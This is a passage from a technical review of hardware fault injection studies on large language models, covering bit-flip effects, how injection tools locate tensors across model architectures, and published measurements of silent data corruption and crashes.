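Chai and colleagues describe their study as the first to inject instruction-level faults into LLM inference. They ran GPT-2 (124 and 774 million parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 1.7 billion) on an A100 GPU. They extended NVBitFI, which normally injects one fault at a random location, to inject several faults per run and to target a chosen instruction type or bit position. The tool first records the kernels in a fault-free run. It then picks a kernel, an instruction in that kernel, a register that the instruction reads, and a bit in that register. During the test run, it flips each chosen bit once.

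They made 4,000 runs per model with between one and eight faults. On average, 21.7% of runs ended abnormally (in an SDC or a DUE) with one fault and 85.6% with eight. They describe this as severe degradation as errors accumulate. But if each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal outcome, the chance that at least one of eight would do so is

$$1-(1-0.217)^8 = 85.9\%$$

The measured figure is almost identical, so the faults show no sign of making each other worse. Most of the increase came from DUEs. SDCs grew much more slowly, probably because a crash ends the run before the model can produce a wrong answer.

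To find out what caused the DUEs, Chai and colleagues made 3,000 single-fault runs per model and read the system logs and error messages. Over 90% of the DUEs came from invalid or misaligned addresses, failed address translations, out-of-range registers and illegal operands. GPT-2 was more prone to out-of-range addresses, and Llama and Qwen to out-of-range registers. Chai and colleagues suggest that the heavily fused kernels in the two newer families put more pressure on registers.

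They also traced 200 SDCs through the GPU's machine code. Numerical errors caused 89% of them and address errors caused 11%. In one numerical case, a flip partway through a kernel changed a reciprocal from about 0.2 to $6.8\times10^{37}$. No PyTorch hook could have reached the value at that point. In one address case, the kernel computed the right value and wrote it to the wrong place.

If those 200 SDCs came from all 18,000 runs, the SDC rate was 1.1%, and about 19 in 20 abnormal outcomes were DUEs. A tensor-level campaign would miss nearly all of the DUEs. This omission matters a lot for estimating how often a service will fail, but less for estimating how often it will give wrong answers without warning, because the operator can detect a crash and rerun the request.

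The SDCs were concentrated at bit 30. Flipping it caused SDCs in up to 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2, respectively 26.5 and 95.8 times the rates for low-order bits. Flipping the adjacent sign bit caused far fewer.

The experiment may have missed a second peak at bit 14. To save time, Chai and colleagues tested only every fourth bit from 0 to 28, plus bits 30 and 31, so they skipped bit 14. GPU matrix instructions often pack two 16-bit numbers into one register, which makes bit 14 the top exponent bit of the lower number. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped every bit of such a register during training and found the two halves almost equally sensitive. The code printed by Chai and colleagues includes half-precision instructions, so bit 14 was probably worth testing.

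Bit 0 was also unusual. Flipping it caused DUEs in 26.4% of runs, compared with an average of 17.15% for low-order bits. The paper doesn't explain this, but flipping the last bit of an even address makes it odd, and a GPU can't load a multi-byte value from an odd address.

### The model vulnerability factor

Chai and colleagues define a model vulnerability factor (MVF) as the SDC rate plus the DUE rate, which gives the probability that one injected fault visibly affects the run. Qwen3-0.6B had the highest MVF of the six models. Because DUEs are much more common than SDCs, the MVF mostly measures crashes, and a model with a low MVF could still produce more silent errors than other models.

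They also tried to predict the MVF from individual instruction types. They injected 500 faults into each measured type to get its own failure probability $v_i$, and then weighted it by $p_i$, that type's share of all the instructions executed:

$$\text{MVF} \approx \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Instruction types that hadn't been measured were assigned the average for similar instructions. Additions and matrix multiplications made up much of the work and were among the least vulnerable types. Shifts, logical operations and address calculations were much more vulnerable but rare. Faults in integer instructions mostly caused DUEs, while floating-point instructions accounted for 59% of the SDCs.

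The estimate was within 7% of the measured MVF for GPT-2 and within 24% for every other model except Qwen3-1.7B (29.3%). It tended to be too high but preserved the relative trends between models. Chai and colleagues attribute the error to dependencies between instructions, but this doesn't explain the error for single faults. If the averaging weights match how often the injector picks each instruction type, the weighted average equals the MVF exactly, however much the instructions depend on one another. More likely causes are the substituted averages, the small samples, and weights that don't match the injector's choices. For example, an injector that first picks a kernel, with every kernel equally likely, and then picks an instruction within it would over-represent short kernels.

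The agreement also isn't evidence that the MVF matches real hardware, since both numbers come from the same injector. Picking instructions at random gives a simple addition the same weight as a matrix instruction, even though the matrix instruction does far more arithmetic on a much larger circuit, which a particle is more likely to hit.

### Components, layers and tasks

In a further 5,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues compared each layer's activations with the golden run to find which component the fault had affected. They define a component's vulnerability as the number of wrong model outputs divided by the number of times that component's own output changed. The output layer, lm_head, was the most vulnerable in every model, exceeding 0.18 in Qwen3-0.6B. Attention and the MLP scored roughly 0.03 to 0.06, and LayerNorm was generally below 0.02. No later layers can absorb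 an error in lm_head, which probably explains much of the difference. Sun and colleagues' averages leave out lm_head, which may be the most sensitive part of the model.

These figures measure vulnerability after a component's output has changed. They don't include how often faults hit each component, so lm_head could be the most vulnerable component and still cause a minority of all failures.

The layer results were uneven:

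- In GPT-2, layers 0, 1, 9 and 10 stood out. GPT-2-large had a higher overall error rate, with peaks at layers 0 to 2, 13, 21, 23 and 27.
- Llama3.2-1B stayed below 0.1 throughout, while layer 0 of Llama3.2-3B reached nearly 0.3 before the rate fell and levelled off.
- Most Qwen3 layers were below 0.05, with isolated peaks at layer 18 of the smaller model and layer 24 of the larger.

Some of these peaks may be noise. At an SDC rate of about 1.1%, 5,000 runs would produce around 55 SDCs, or two per layer in a 28-layer model. The high value at layer 0 of Llama3.2-3B is more believable than an isolated peak in the middle of Qwen3, because early layers also stood out in both GPT-2 models.

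The comparison between tasks is even weaker, because instruction-level injection was so slow that Chai and colleagues used only one example from each of six datasets. Faults did the least damage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where some models still answered correctly about 60% of the time with eight faults. They did the most damage to language modelling on WikiText-2 and summarisation on XSum. GPT-2's success rate on its WikiText-2 passage fell from 68.6% to under 10%.

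A 60% success rate after eight independent faults implies a failure rate of about 6% per fault, far below the 21.7% average. More lenient scoring can't fully explain the gap, because most abnormal outcomes are crashes and a crashed run fails under any scoring rule. The GSM8K runs must have crashed much less often, perhaps because their mix of kernels was different. One prompt per dataset is too few to tell whether task difficulty contributed.

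### Are larger models more robust?

The answer depends on which of their measures you use.

| Larger model compared with smaller | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVF | lower | lower | lower |
| Component vulnerability | 43.75% lower | 14.63% higher | 46.26% lower |
| Tasks on which it was more reliable | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The larger model was less reliable on GSM8K in all three families. Chai and colleagues also report that peak layer error rates rise with size, although the larger GPT-2's components were less vulnerable. They conclude that the effect of scaling varies with task and architecture. But two sizes per family and one prompt per task aren't enough to identify a size effect. The clearest result is the consistent fall in MVF, which mostly reflects crashes.

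### How far can tensor-level results be trusted?

Tensor-level injection reproduces a flipped bit in a stored weight almost exactly, because the GPU reads the same wrong number whether a particle or a script changed it. The main uncertainties are how often these flips happen and whether ECC catches them. Computation faults are harder to reproduce, because the experimenter has to guess how a fault in a circuit will change a layer's output.

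*FIdelity* (2020) tackled that problem by using knowledge of an accelerator's design to work out which output values each hardware fault could corrupt. It reports that the resulting software faults closely matched RTL simulations of NVDLA, an NVIDIA accelerator, and used them in 46 million injections. Tonetto and colleagues note that for some control faults, *FIdelity* uses random values instead of the exact ones. The match with RTL simulations is good evidence that software injection can be accurate when someone derives the fault model from the hardware. It is little help in judging whether flipping one random bit in a layer's output is accurate.

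Later comparisons show that that simpler method can miss many failures. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) tested three image classifiers with permanent faults. Instruction-level injection produced a DUE in up to 47.5% of cases, while tensor-level injection never produced one. The ranking of the protection methods also changed with the injection level.

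Even instruction-level injection can rank programs differently from a lower-level simulation. When Yang and colleagues compared NVBitFI with microarchitecture-level simulation, the two methods disagreed about which of two programs was more vulnerable in 23 of 55 pairs, or 42%. Guessing would give 50%. One reason is that NVBitFI only corrupts values in use, while a real particle may hit an idle register or a cache line that the GPU discards before anything reads it. However, none of the programs was an LLM, and the simulated GPU had no ECC. On a GPU with ECC on its registers and caches, the hardware would correct most of the single-bit faults in this comparison.

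The comparison most relevant to transformers comes from Tonetto and colleagues. They simulate at RTL only the small piece of a matrix multiplication that contains the fault and run the rest in PyTorch, which is only 6% slower on average than software injection. They tested ten image classifiers with 8-bit integer arithmetic, including two vision transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S. The table shows the percentage of faults that changed the predicted class in five of these classifiers.

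| Model | Type | Software injection | RTL injection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | transformer | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | convolutional | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| ResNeXt32 | convolutional | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |

Software injection overstated vulnerability by a factor of 5.3 on average, but by almost 11 for the transformers and at most 5.5 for the convolutional networks. It made DeiT-T look nearly four times as fragile as MobileNetV2, although DeiT-T was slightly more robust at RTL. Dividing all tensor-level results by five therefore won't correct them, and they may rank architectures in the wrong order. The models and the simulated array were small, so the factor of 11 may not apply to an LLM on a GPU.

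Beam experiments suggest that single-bit injection can instead underestimate the rate of wrong outputs. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed GPUs to neutrons while running image networks on them. For the object detector YOLOv3, the rate of wrong detections was 8.66 times the rate from single-bit injection with NVBitFI. GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, and one fault in the shared control logic can corrupt the whole group. When the injector corrupted all 32 threads, its results came close to the beam's. The match may somewhat overstate the injector's accuracy, because the researchers injected faults only on video frames where the beam had already caused serious errors.

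Both results can be right. The hardware masks many faults before they reach a tensor, so assuming that every fault reaches one overstates the risk. The faults that do reach a tensor often corrupt many values at once, so modeling them as a single flipped bit understates their effect, and these two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) have since measured what the surviving faults look like. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, they put tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's AI chips) in neutron, proton and heavy-ion beams and found that faults corrupt rectangular regions of a tensor. They built these patterns into a software injector, which predicted failure rates within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. Some agreement is expected because they tuned the injector on experimental data, but a factor of 1.7 is still much smaller than the gaps above.

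Transformers have also been tested in radiation beams, though the published tests mostly concern images. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* combines over 70 hours of neutron exposure with 600 hours of software simulation, covering 12 vision transformers on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) tests similar models on a low-power Google chip. Image tests like these don't cover token-by-token generation or the KV cache.

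No equivalent check appears to exist for an LLM generating text on a data-centre GPU. The closest work, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), studies training. It collected over 6,000 error patterns from RTL simulations of the H100 and replayed them in tensors. The patterns include 3×3 patches and whole corrupted rows. They come from permanent defects, so they may not match the transient errors caused by a particle strike. Experiments on inference could still inject patches and rows alongside single flips with little extra effort. If changing the pattern changes the order of two models, the single-flip ranking isn't reliable.

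## How can one injector find the same place in differently built models?

To compare two models, an experimenter has to put the same fault in the same place in each. A tensor-level injector finds that place by name, but developers name and divide the parts of a transformer differently. If a name matches nothing, the script usually stops with an error and the experimenter loses a few minutes. Matching the wrong tensor is worse, because the campaign then finishes and produces plausible numbers.

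### Names and roles

Most LLM studies load their models through Hugging Face's Transformers software library. The table gives that library's names for the main parts of five model families. OPT is an older family from Meta, Phi-3 is the Microsoft family that includes Phi-3.5-mini, and DistilBERT is a small relative of BERT often used to classify text.

| Role | GPT-2 | OPT | Llama | Phi-3 | DistilBERT |
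|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of blocks | transformer.h | model.decoder.layers | model.layers | model.layers | distilbert.transformer.layer |
| Query, key, value | c_attn (fused) | q_proj, k_proj, v_proj | q_proj, k_proj, v_proj | qkv_proj (fused) | q_lin, k_lin, v_lin |
| Attention output | attn.c_proj | out_proj | o_proj | o_proj | out_lin |
| MLP, widening | c_fc | fc1 | gate_proj, up_proj | gate_up_proj (fused) | lin1 |
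| MLP, narrowing | mlp.c_proj | fc2 | down_proj | down_proj | lin2 |
| First normalisation | ln_1 | self_attn_layer_norm | input_layernorm | input_layernorm | sa_layer_norm |
| Second normalisation | ln_2 | final_layer_norm | post_attention_layernorm | post_attention_layernorm | output_layer_norm |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
| Linear layers per block | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

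A fused tensor holds several matrices side by side. Hugging Face's *Phi-3* documentation page describes the model as very similar to Llama, except that the query, key and value projections are fused, as are the gate and up projections. The arithmetic is the same, but to corrupt a key weight in Phi-3, the experimenter has to know which rows of `qkv_proj` hold the key weights.

Searching for part of a name can select the wrong tensor without any warning. For example, "v_proj" is part of "qkv_proj", and "up_proj" is part of "gate_up_proj". A substring search for "v_proj" finds the value projection in Llama, but in Phi-3 it selects the fused query, key and value projection, where two thirds of random faults land in the queries or keys. Similarly, a search for "layers.1" also matches layers.10 to layers.19.

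Even an exact match on a module's name can select different places in different models. In Llama, post_attention_layernorm rescales the residual stream to produce the MLP's input. In Gemma 2, the module with the same name rescales attention's output before the block adds it to the residual stream. DistilBERT normalises after each addition, so a fault in the output of its output_layer_norm corrupts the residual stream itself, while a fault in the output of Llama's post_attention_layernorm corrupts only the MLP's input. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and usually adds a learned bias, which gives the injector a second tensor to corrupt.

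How a developer divides the weights into tensors also changes how often each role receives a fault. If an injector picks uniformly at random among a block's linear layers, the down projection receives one fault in four in Phi-3 and one in seven in Llama. Huang and colleagues found this projection the most error-prone part of the block, so Phi-3 could look more fragile than Llama only because it has fewer, larger tensors. Within attention, the query projection in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 outputs, while the key and value projections have 1,024 each. An injector picking a random position in a fused tensor of all three would hit a query weight two thirds of the time, compared with one third if it first chose among three separate tensors.

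An injector can reasonably draw locations in two ways. It can choose the role first, with the same probabilities in every model, which measures how sensitive each role is. Or it can weight every tensor by its number of bits, which measures the risk from a random memory fault. Giving each named module an equal chance doesn't measure either of these.

### Transposed weights and changing software

GPT-2 also stores its weights in a different orientation. Its linear layers use a module called Conv1D, which Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities* describes as working like a linear layer "but the weights are transposed". PyTorch's ordinary linear layer has one row per output and one column per input, and Conv1D has the reverse. The weight at row 5, column 700 therefore connects input 700 to output 5 in Llama, and input 5 to output 700 in GPT-2. In a non-square matrix, swapping the row and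 column will sometimes give an out-of-range index and cause an error. GPT-2's attention output projection is 768 by 768, so swapping them there never causes such an error.

The row and column layout of a weight matrix matters for the whole-row fault patterns found in the hardware simulations. Corrupting a row affects one output of the layer in Llama, but in GPT-2 it affects one input's contribution to every output. The layout makes no difference to a campaign of single flips at uniformly random positions, since every weight is equally likely to be hit either way.

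The same model can also have different modules in different software. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, packs Llama's q_proj, k_proj and v_proj into one qkv_proj when it loads the weights, and does the same with the gate and up projections. Each Llama block then has four linear layers instead of seven. vLLM's GPT-2 code transposes the Conv1D weights when it loads them, so an injector has to swap the row and column numbers from a Hugging Face experiment.

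Blocks also differ in what they return. In vLLM, a GPT-2 block returns the residual stream, while a Llama block returns two tensors: the MLP's output and the residual stream before that output is added. The next normalisation adds them together. A hook that flips a bit in the first tensor a block returns therefore corrupts the stream in GPT-2 but only the MLP's contribution in Llama. Values in the stream and in the MLP's output can differ greatly in size, so the resulting errors can too.

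Interpretability researchers, who edit activations to find out what a model is computing, have run into the same difficulties. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that gives modules standard names while still running the original Hugging Face code. An older tool, TransformerLens, gets uniform names by reimplementing each architecture, which can introduce small numerical differences. This is a drawback for fault injection because the effect of a bit flip depends on the exact bits in memory.

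When nnterp loads a model, it tests whether the outputs have the expected shapes and whether an intervention changes the result. Dumas reports that these tests caught a change in version 4.54 of Transformers on the first day. Llama and Qwen layers had begun to return a plain tensor instead of a tuple (a list with the tensor inside), which caused silent bugs in many experiments. Code that took the first item of the output used to get the activations for the whole batch, but after the update it would get only those for the first prompt.

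But an injector can't simply adopt nnterp's names, because the library covers attention and MLP modules only as wholes. Dumas lists access to queries, keys, values and the MLP's intermediate activations as future work.

### GoldenTransformer

GoldenTransformer, by Howard, is built from small fault classes that share a common base, and users can write their own. There are four groups:

- Layer faults corrupt the attention mask or apply dropout, which sets random values to zero.
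- Activation faults clamp values, add noise or zero them at random.
- Weight faults flip bits or overwrite weights with random corruption.
- Attention faults add noise to the mask or switch off whole heads.

An experiment runner applies each fault and measures accuracy, latency or perplexity (how badly the model predicts a text). It saves the results as JSON files.

Each class has a severity setting whose meaning depends on the class. For bit flips, it is the probability of flipping a bit in the mantissa. For activation faults, it may be the size of the noise or the fraction of values affected. A severity of 0.1 in one class is therefore not comparable with 0.1 in another, and a graph with severity on the horizontal axis should show only one class.

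The layer fault finds its target by searching for a list of blocks named transformer.h, as in GPT-2, or transformer. Llama's list is named model.layers and OPT's is named model.decoder.layers, so a user would need to extend the search before comparing GPT-2 with a newer model.

### LLMFI

LLMFI, by Huang and colleagues, has the user specify what to inject, where, and when as separate settings in a configuration file. Its Injector defines the fault, using the usual hook on a module's output for computation faults and a hook that alters the weight just before the module runs for memory faults. Because the weight changes during the run, a memory fault can start halfway through an answer, which isn't possible with a script that edits the weights beforehand.

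The Inspector reads the model's structure and finds the target by pattern matching. The user can ask for a submodule such as qkv_proj, a functional layer such as self-attention, or a whole block. Patterns handle differences in spelling well, but they can't split a fused tensor. DeepSeek and Gemma, two of the three main models in the study, have separate query, key and value projections, so the user still has to decide what "qkv_proj" should mean in those models.

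The Scheduler determines when the fault is injected. To separate the prefill stage from the first-token stage, LLMFI runs them as two passes and then generates the remaining tokens one by one. In the published pseudocode, the first pass processes the whole prompt, and the second processes the last prompt token again using the cache from the first. Huang and colleagues report that their fault-free accuracy matches the official figures, so either the effect of this duplicate token is small or the real code removes it. In either case, the golden run should use the same two passes, or the comparison would include the effect of the extra token.

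The extra pass and the hooks add little running time. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a run of Phi-3.5-mini took 870 to 920 milliseconds with LLMFI and 780 to 840 without it. The overhead stayed within about 10 to 15% for long answers, and was highest for faults late in generation because the hooks must keep checking whether the chosen step has arrived.

### LLMEI

LLMEI, by Wen and colleagues, is designed to inject many bit flips at once. It allocates an empty map for each target tensor, with one entry per bit, then fills the maps at random according to the user's JSON file, which can hold different settings for each target.

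To apply a map, LLMEI reads each number's bits as an integer. In FP16, the bits of 0.5 read as 14,336. Flipping bit 14 adds 16,384, giving 30,720, which becomes 32,768 when the bits are read as FP16 again. PyTorch can do this to a whole tensor in one operation, without the slow outside libraries that earlier tools used for each number.

If each map entry occupies one byte, a 16-bit weight needs a 16-byte map, so holding all the maps for a model with 7 billion weights at once would take 112 GB, compared with 14 GB for the weights. Building one map at a time avoids most of this memory use. A single flip doesn't require a map, because the experimenter can edit one integer directly.

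LLMEI hardly had to deal with the naming problem, because all its models come from families whose code follows Llama's names. Wen and colleagues targeted four groups: self_attn, mlp, lm_head and embed_tokens. GPT-2 or OPT would have been a harder test, since each uses some different names.

### GoldenTransformer's two experiments

Howard tried GoldenTransformer on two small models and presents the results as preliminary. In the first experiment, the tool added Gaussian noise to the weights of a DistilBERT model that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It targeted one layer at a time, with a 5% or 10% chance of altering each weight, and repeated this with 30 random seeds. Accuracy fell significantly for every layer. At 5%, layer 1 had the lowest average accuracy and the largest spread, which could mean that damage to early layers is only sometimes severe.

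The test used only 50 reviews, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 2 points. Using several seeds varies where the noise lands but doesn't remove the uncertainty from using so few reviews. The paper also doesn't give the size of the noise. A DistilBERT block has about 7 million weights, so altering 5% of them changes roughly 350,000, far more than a soft error would. The experiment shows that the tool works and that heavy noise does harm, but not how the model would respond to a hardware fault.

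The second experiment flipped single mantissa bits in the smallest GPT-2, again with 30 seeds, and measured perplexity on 100 lines of WikiText-2, each cut to 32 tokens. Perplexity rose significantly only for flips in layer 7. The paper still concludes that the flips had no significant impact, which is probably the better reading. Even if flips had no real effect in any layer, ten independent tests at the 95% level would flag at least one layer about 40% of the time. Mantissa flips would be expected to produce a null result, so this one doesn't show that GPT-2 resists flips in the exponent. The experiment also left out the last two of GPT-2's 12 blocks, and Huang and colleagues found the final blocks the most sensitive in the models they tested.

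#### Ten layers or six?

The DistilBERT experiment reports results for "the first 10 transformer layers", but DistilBERT normally has six. Hugging Face's configuration defaults to six, and Keras' *DistilBertTextClassifier model* lists the standard version as a 6-layer model.

The model Howard used, TextAttack's *distilbert-base-uncased-imdb*, is not an exception, as its size shows. Its weights file is 268 MB. At 4 bytes per weight, that is 67 million weights, which matches six blocks plus a small classifier. Four more blocks would add about 28 million weights and bring the file to roughly 380 MB.

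So the ten layers can't be ten blocks, but they may be smaller pieces, such as individual weight matrices. DistilBERT has six linear layers per block, so the first ten would end partway through the second block. Accuracy fell in all ten cases, so the faults did affect the model, but the horizontal axis of the results doesn't necessarily show depth. The finding about layer 1 could then concern one matrix in the first block rather than an entire early block.

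Any injector that finds its targets by number can easily produce a mismatch like this, and a log prevents it. For each fault, the log should record the full module name, block number, role, tensor shape, number format, position and bit. It should also record the library version, because a minor update can change a lot.

### One tensor, several roles

Even with a perfect map of names, one stored number can serve several parts of the model. The most common case is tied embeddings, where the same matrix turns input tokens into vectors and scores output tokens. Many models do this, including GPT-2 and Llama3.2-1B. In Llama3.2-1B, the shared matrix holds about a fifth of all the weights.

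In a tied model, a flip in the row for one token has two effects. It changes the input vector whenever that token appears in the text. It also changes the token's score at every step, because the score is the dot product of that row with the final normalised stream. If the flip adds an error $\delta$ to entry $d$ of the row, the score changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \delta\,x_d$$

where $x_d$ is the matching entry of the stream. With a huge $\delta$, the model will always choose the token when $x_d$ has the same sign as $\delta$, and never choose it when the sign is opposite. In an untied model, a flip in the input embedding does nothing at all unless the token appears.

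Wen and colleagues found embed_tokens the most robust of their four groups and lm_head less robust. This difference makes sense only if the two are stored separately, so the finding shouldn't be applied to models that tie them.

Tied tensors can also complicate injection. PyTorch's standard list of parameters includes each tensor once, so a script that loops over GPT-2's parameters finds the embedding but no lm_head weight. A script that uses a list containing both names may flip bits in the same memory twice, which doubles the error rate if the flips are independent and cancels them out if they are identical. When a model spans several GPUs, the first and last may each hold a copy of the tied tensor, and then one flip affects only the embedding or only lm_head.

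Attention heads share tensors too. In Hugging Face's documented Phi-3 configuration, `num_key_value_heads` determines how many query heads use each key and value head. Phi-3-mini has 32 of each, so an error in one key head reaches one query head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key/value heads, so the same error reaches four. Key faults will therefore do wider damage in Llama when a campaign injects one fault per run. At a fixed bit error rate, this is partly offset because Llama has a quarter as many key weights as it would with 32 key heads, and so receives fewer key faults.

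Quantised models have a third kind of shared number, the scale. If 128 INT8 weights share an FP16 scale of 0.01, flipping the top bit of one weight changes it by 128 steps, or 1.28, and leaves the other 127 unchanged. Flipping the top exponent bit of the scale multiplies it by 65,536, to about 655, and every nonzero weight in the group grows by the same factor. A weight stored as 50 goes from 0.5 to about 32,800. Any weight stored as 100 or more, positive or negative, becomes infinite if the model converts it back to FP16.

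Only one of the group's 1,040 bits has this effect, so a modest number of random flips could miss it. An injector that targets only the integer weights will never find it and will make the quantised model look safer than it is. Some quantisation libraries also store their scales as buffers, which PyTorch lists separately from parameters, so an injector that goes through only the parameters will miss them. GoldenEye, by Mahmoud and colleagues, injected errors into such metadata separately from the data values in 2022, and LLM campaigns on quantised models should do the same.

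### Confirming that the fault landed

Most random bit flips are harmless, so if the injector misses its target, the results look much like those from a robust model. The experimenter therefore needs direct evidence that each fault occurred.

The simplest check is to compare the value's bit patterns before and after the injection, which should differ in exactly the chosen bit. This catches a script that alters only a temporary copy. It also catches one that converts a BF16 number to FP32, flips one of the lowest bits and converts it back, since rounding usually removes the flip.

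Next, the experimenter can count how many elements changed in the target tensor. A single bit flip should change one. A count of zero means the fault missed the tensor, and a larger count often means that the code selected a whole row or prompt. The check should compare the elements' bits as integers, because floating-point comparison treats NaN as different from itself and −0 as equal to 0, so it can report a change that didn't happen or miss one that did. Running the same check on the other tensors, at least for a few trial faults, reveals whether any share storage with the target.

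For activations, the number of times the hook acts also matters. A hook on a linear layer runs on every forward pass, so it runs about 200 times during a 200-token answer. To simulate a transient fault, the hook should alter the tensor once and then be disarmed. If it stays armed, the campaign simulates a permanent defect instead.

Two control runs are also worthwhile. In one, the hook is active but flips nothing, so the output should match the golden run exactly, and any difference comes from the injector. In the other, the fault is enormous, and the output should change. Dumas's intervention test, which runs whenever a model loads, uses the same idea as this second control.

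After restoring the model, the experimenter should rerun the prompt with an empty KV cache and compare the output with the golden run. They should also compare a checksum of the weights with one taken before the injection, because a leftover flip may leave the output for that prompt unchanged but corrupt the next. Restoring a weight by subtracting the error is unreliable, because rounding loses the original value when the error is huge, and arithmetic can't undo an infinite error.

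## What does a fault in a weight do?

After a fault corrupts a weight, the model uses the wrong value on every pass until the experimenter restores it. Flipping the same bits again restores the weight exactly, even if the fault had turned it into infinity or NaN.

This persistence matters most for long answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the three models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 42.43% without faults. A single computation fault during prefill lowered the average to 40.18%, and a weight fault starting in the same stage lowered it to 38.23%. The weight fault recurs at every later token, while the computation fault happens only once, although its traces can survive in the KV cache.

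### One wrong column or one wrong row

A weight fault also spreads differently within a single pass. In the example below, a layer with two inputs and two outputs processes a prompt of three tokens. Each row of the first matrix holds one token's inputs, and the corresponding row of the result holds that token's outputs.

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2.5\\4&2\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

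Suppose a fault changes the weight connecting the first input to the second output from 0.5 to 100.5. All three tokens use this weight. In a separate run, the weights are correct, but a fault adds 100 to the second output of token 2.

| Token | Correct outputs | With the wrong weight | With the wrong activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2.5 | 5, **102.5** | 5, 2.5 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 4, **202** | 4, **102** |
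| 3 | 1, 0.5 | 1, **−99.5** | 1, 0.5 |

The wrong weight corrupts a whole column, meaning one output feature for every token. If the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is wrong by $\delta$, the error for token $t$ is

$$\Delta y_{t,j} = \delta\, x_{t,i}$$

so a token escapes only if its input $x_{t,i}$ is zero. The wrong activation corrupts one entry.

The next linear layer computes each token's outputs from all of that token's features. After the weight fault, every token has one bad feature, so nearly every number in the next layer's output is wrong. After the activation fault, only token 2's row is wrong. The error stays in that row until attention uses token 2's key and value to compute token 3's output. Token 1 remains correct because a token in these models never attends to later ones.

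Sun and colleagues traced both patterns in a real model by flipping the top bit at one position in the up projection of block 10. When they flipped the bit in the weight, the error filled a column of that layer's output and then the whole output of the next layer. When they flipped it in the layer's output, the error filled one row of the next layer's output, and the following normalisation masked it. They say this difference in spread is why memory faults do more harm.

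If that's right, weight faults should no longer do more harm than computation faults when the model processes only one token, as in Huang and colleagues' first-token stage, and they don't. Average accuracy on BoolQ was 83.71% without faults, 83.12% with a weight fault starting at that stage and 79.47% with a computation fault. The spread across tokens explains why the weight fault does less harm here than in prefill, but not why the computation fault is so much worse. That is probably due to the size of the error. The flip that turns an FP16 activation of 0.5 into 32,768 turns a weight of 0.02 into only about 1,300, which the layer then multiplies by an input that is often below 1. The finding that memory faults are worse therefore applies to faults that last through a whole prompt or answer.

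### Thirteen million injections

Sun and colleagues mainly compared three general-purpose models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They also tested Llama2-7B, ALMA-7B (a version of Llama2-7B fine-tuned for translation) and a version of Llama3.1-8B fine-tuned for summarising. Five of the nine datasets were multiple-choice. The other four required written mathematical solutions (GSM8K), translations from German, summaries, or answers drawn from a passage. For the multiple-choice and mathematics datasets, they made 1,000 runs per question and used standard subsets of 100 inputs to limit computation. The 13 million injections therefore sample fault locations much more thoroughly than they sample questions.

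All the losses below are relative to the same model's score without faults.

| Runs included | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All | 2.28% |
| Multiple-choice tasks | 1.65% |
| Generative tasks | 3.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple-choice) | 0.04% |
| GSM8K | 3.85% |
| GSM8K, memory faults, Falcon3-7B | 9.36% |
| GSM8K, memory faults, Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% |

The last two rows average 11.2%. If each model and each of the three fault models counts equally, computation faults must have caused a drop of only about 0.2% on GSM8K for the dataset's average drop to be 3.85%. So nearly all the damage on GSM8K, the most vulnerable dataset, came from faults in weights.

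TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Sun and colleagues call it the most resilient task, but they also report that computation faults considerably improved scores on it. The 0.04% average therefore probably combines a gain under computation faults with a loss under memory faults, and an average near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers stayed the same.

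For GSM8K, Sun and colleagues also separated distorted outputs from subtly wrong ones. In one of the latter, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a solution, and the model carried the mistake through to the end. Computation faults distorted 0.89% to 1.21% of outputs, compared with 13.28% for memory faults. Subtle errors outnumbered distorted outputs in every case except Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults. If the 13.28% refers to that model, distortion alone accounts for almost all of its 13.09% loss, which would mean that about one in eight weight faults distorts the output and most of the rest have no effect.

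Sun and colleagues leave out the embedding and lm_head because the blocks do most of the computation. That reason suits computation faults, but the number of memory faults a layer receives depends on how many bits it stores. In Llama3.1-8B, the embedding and lm_head together hold about 1.05 billion of the 8 billion weights, so roughly 13% of random memory faults would occur there.

#### Differences between models

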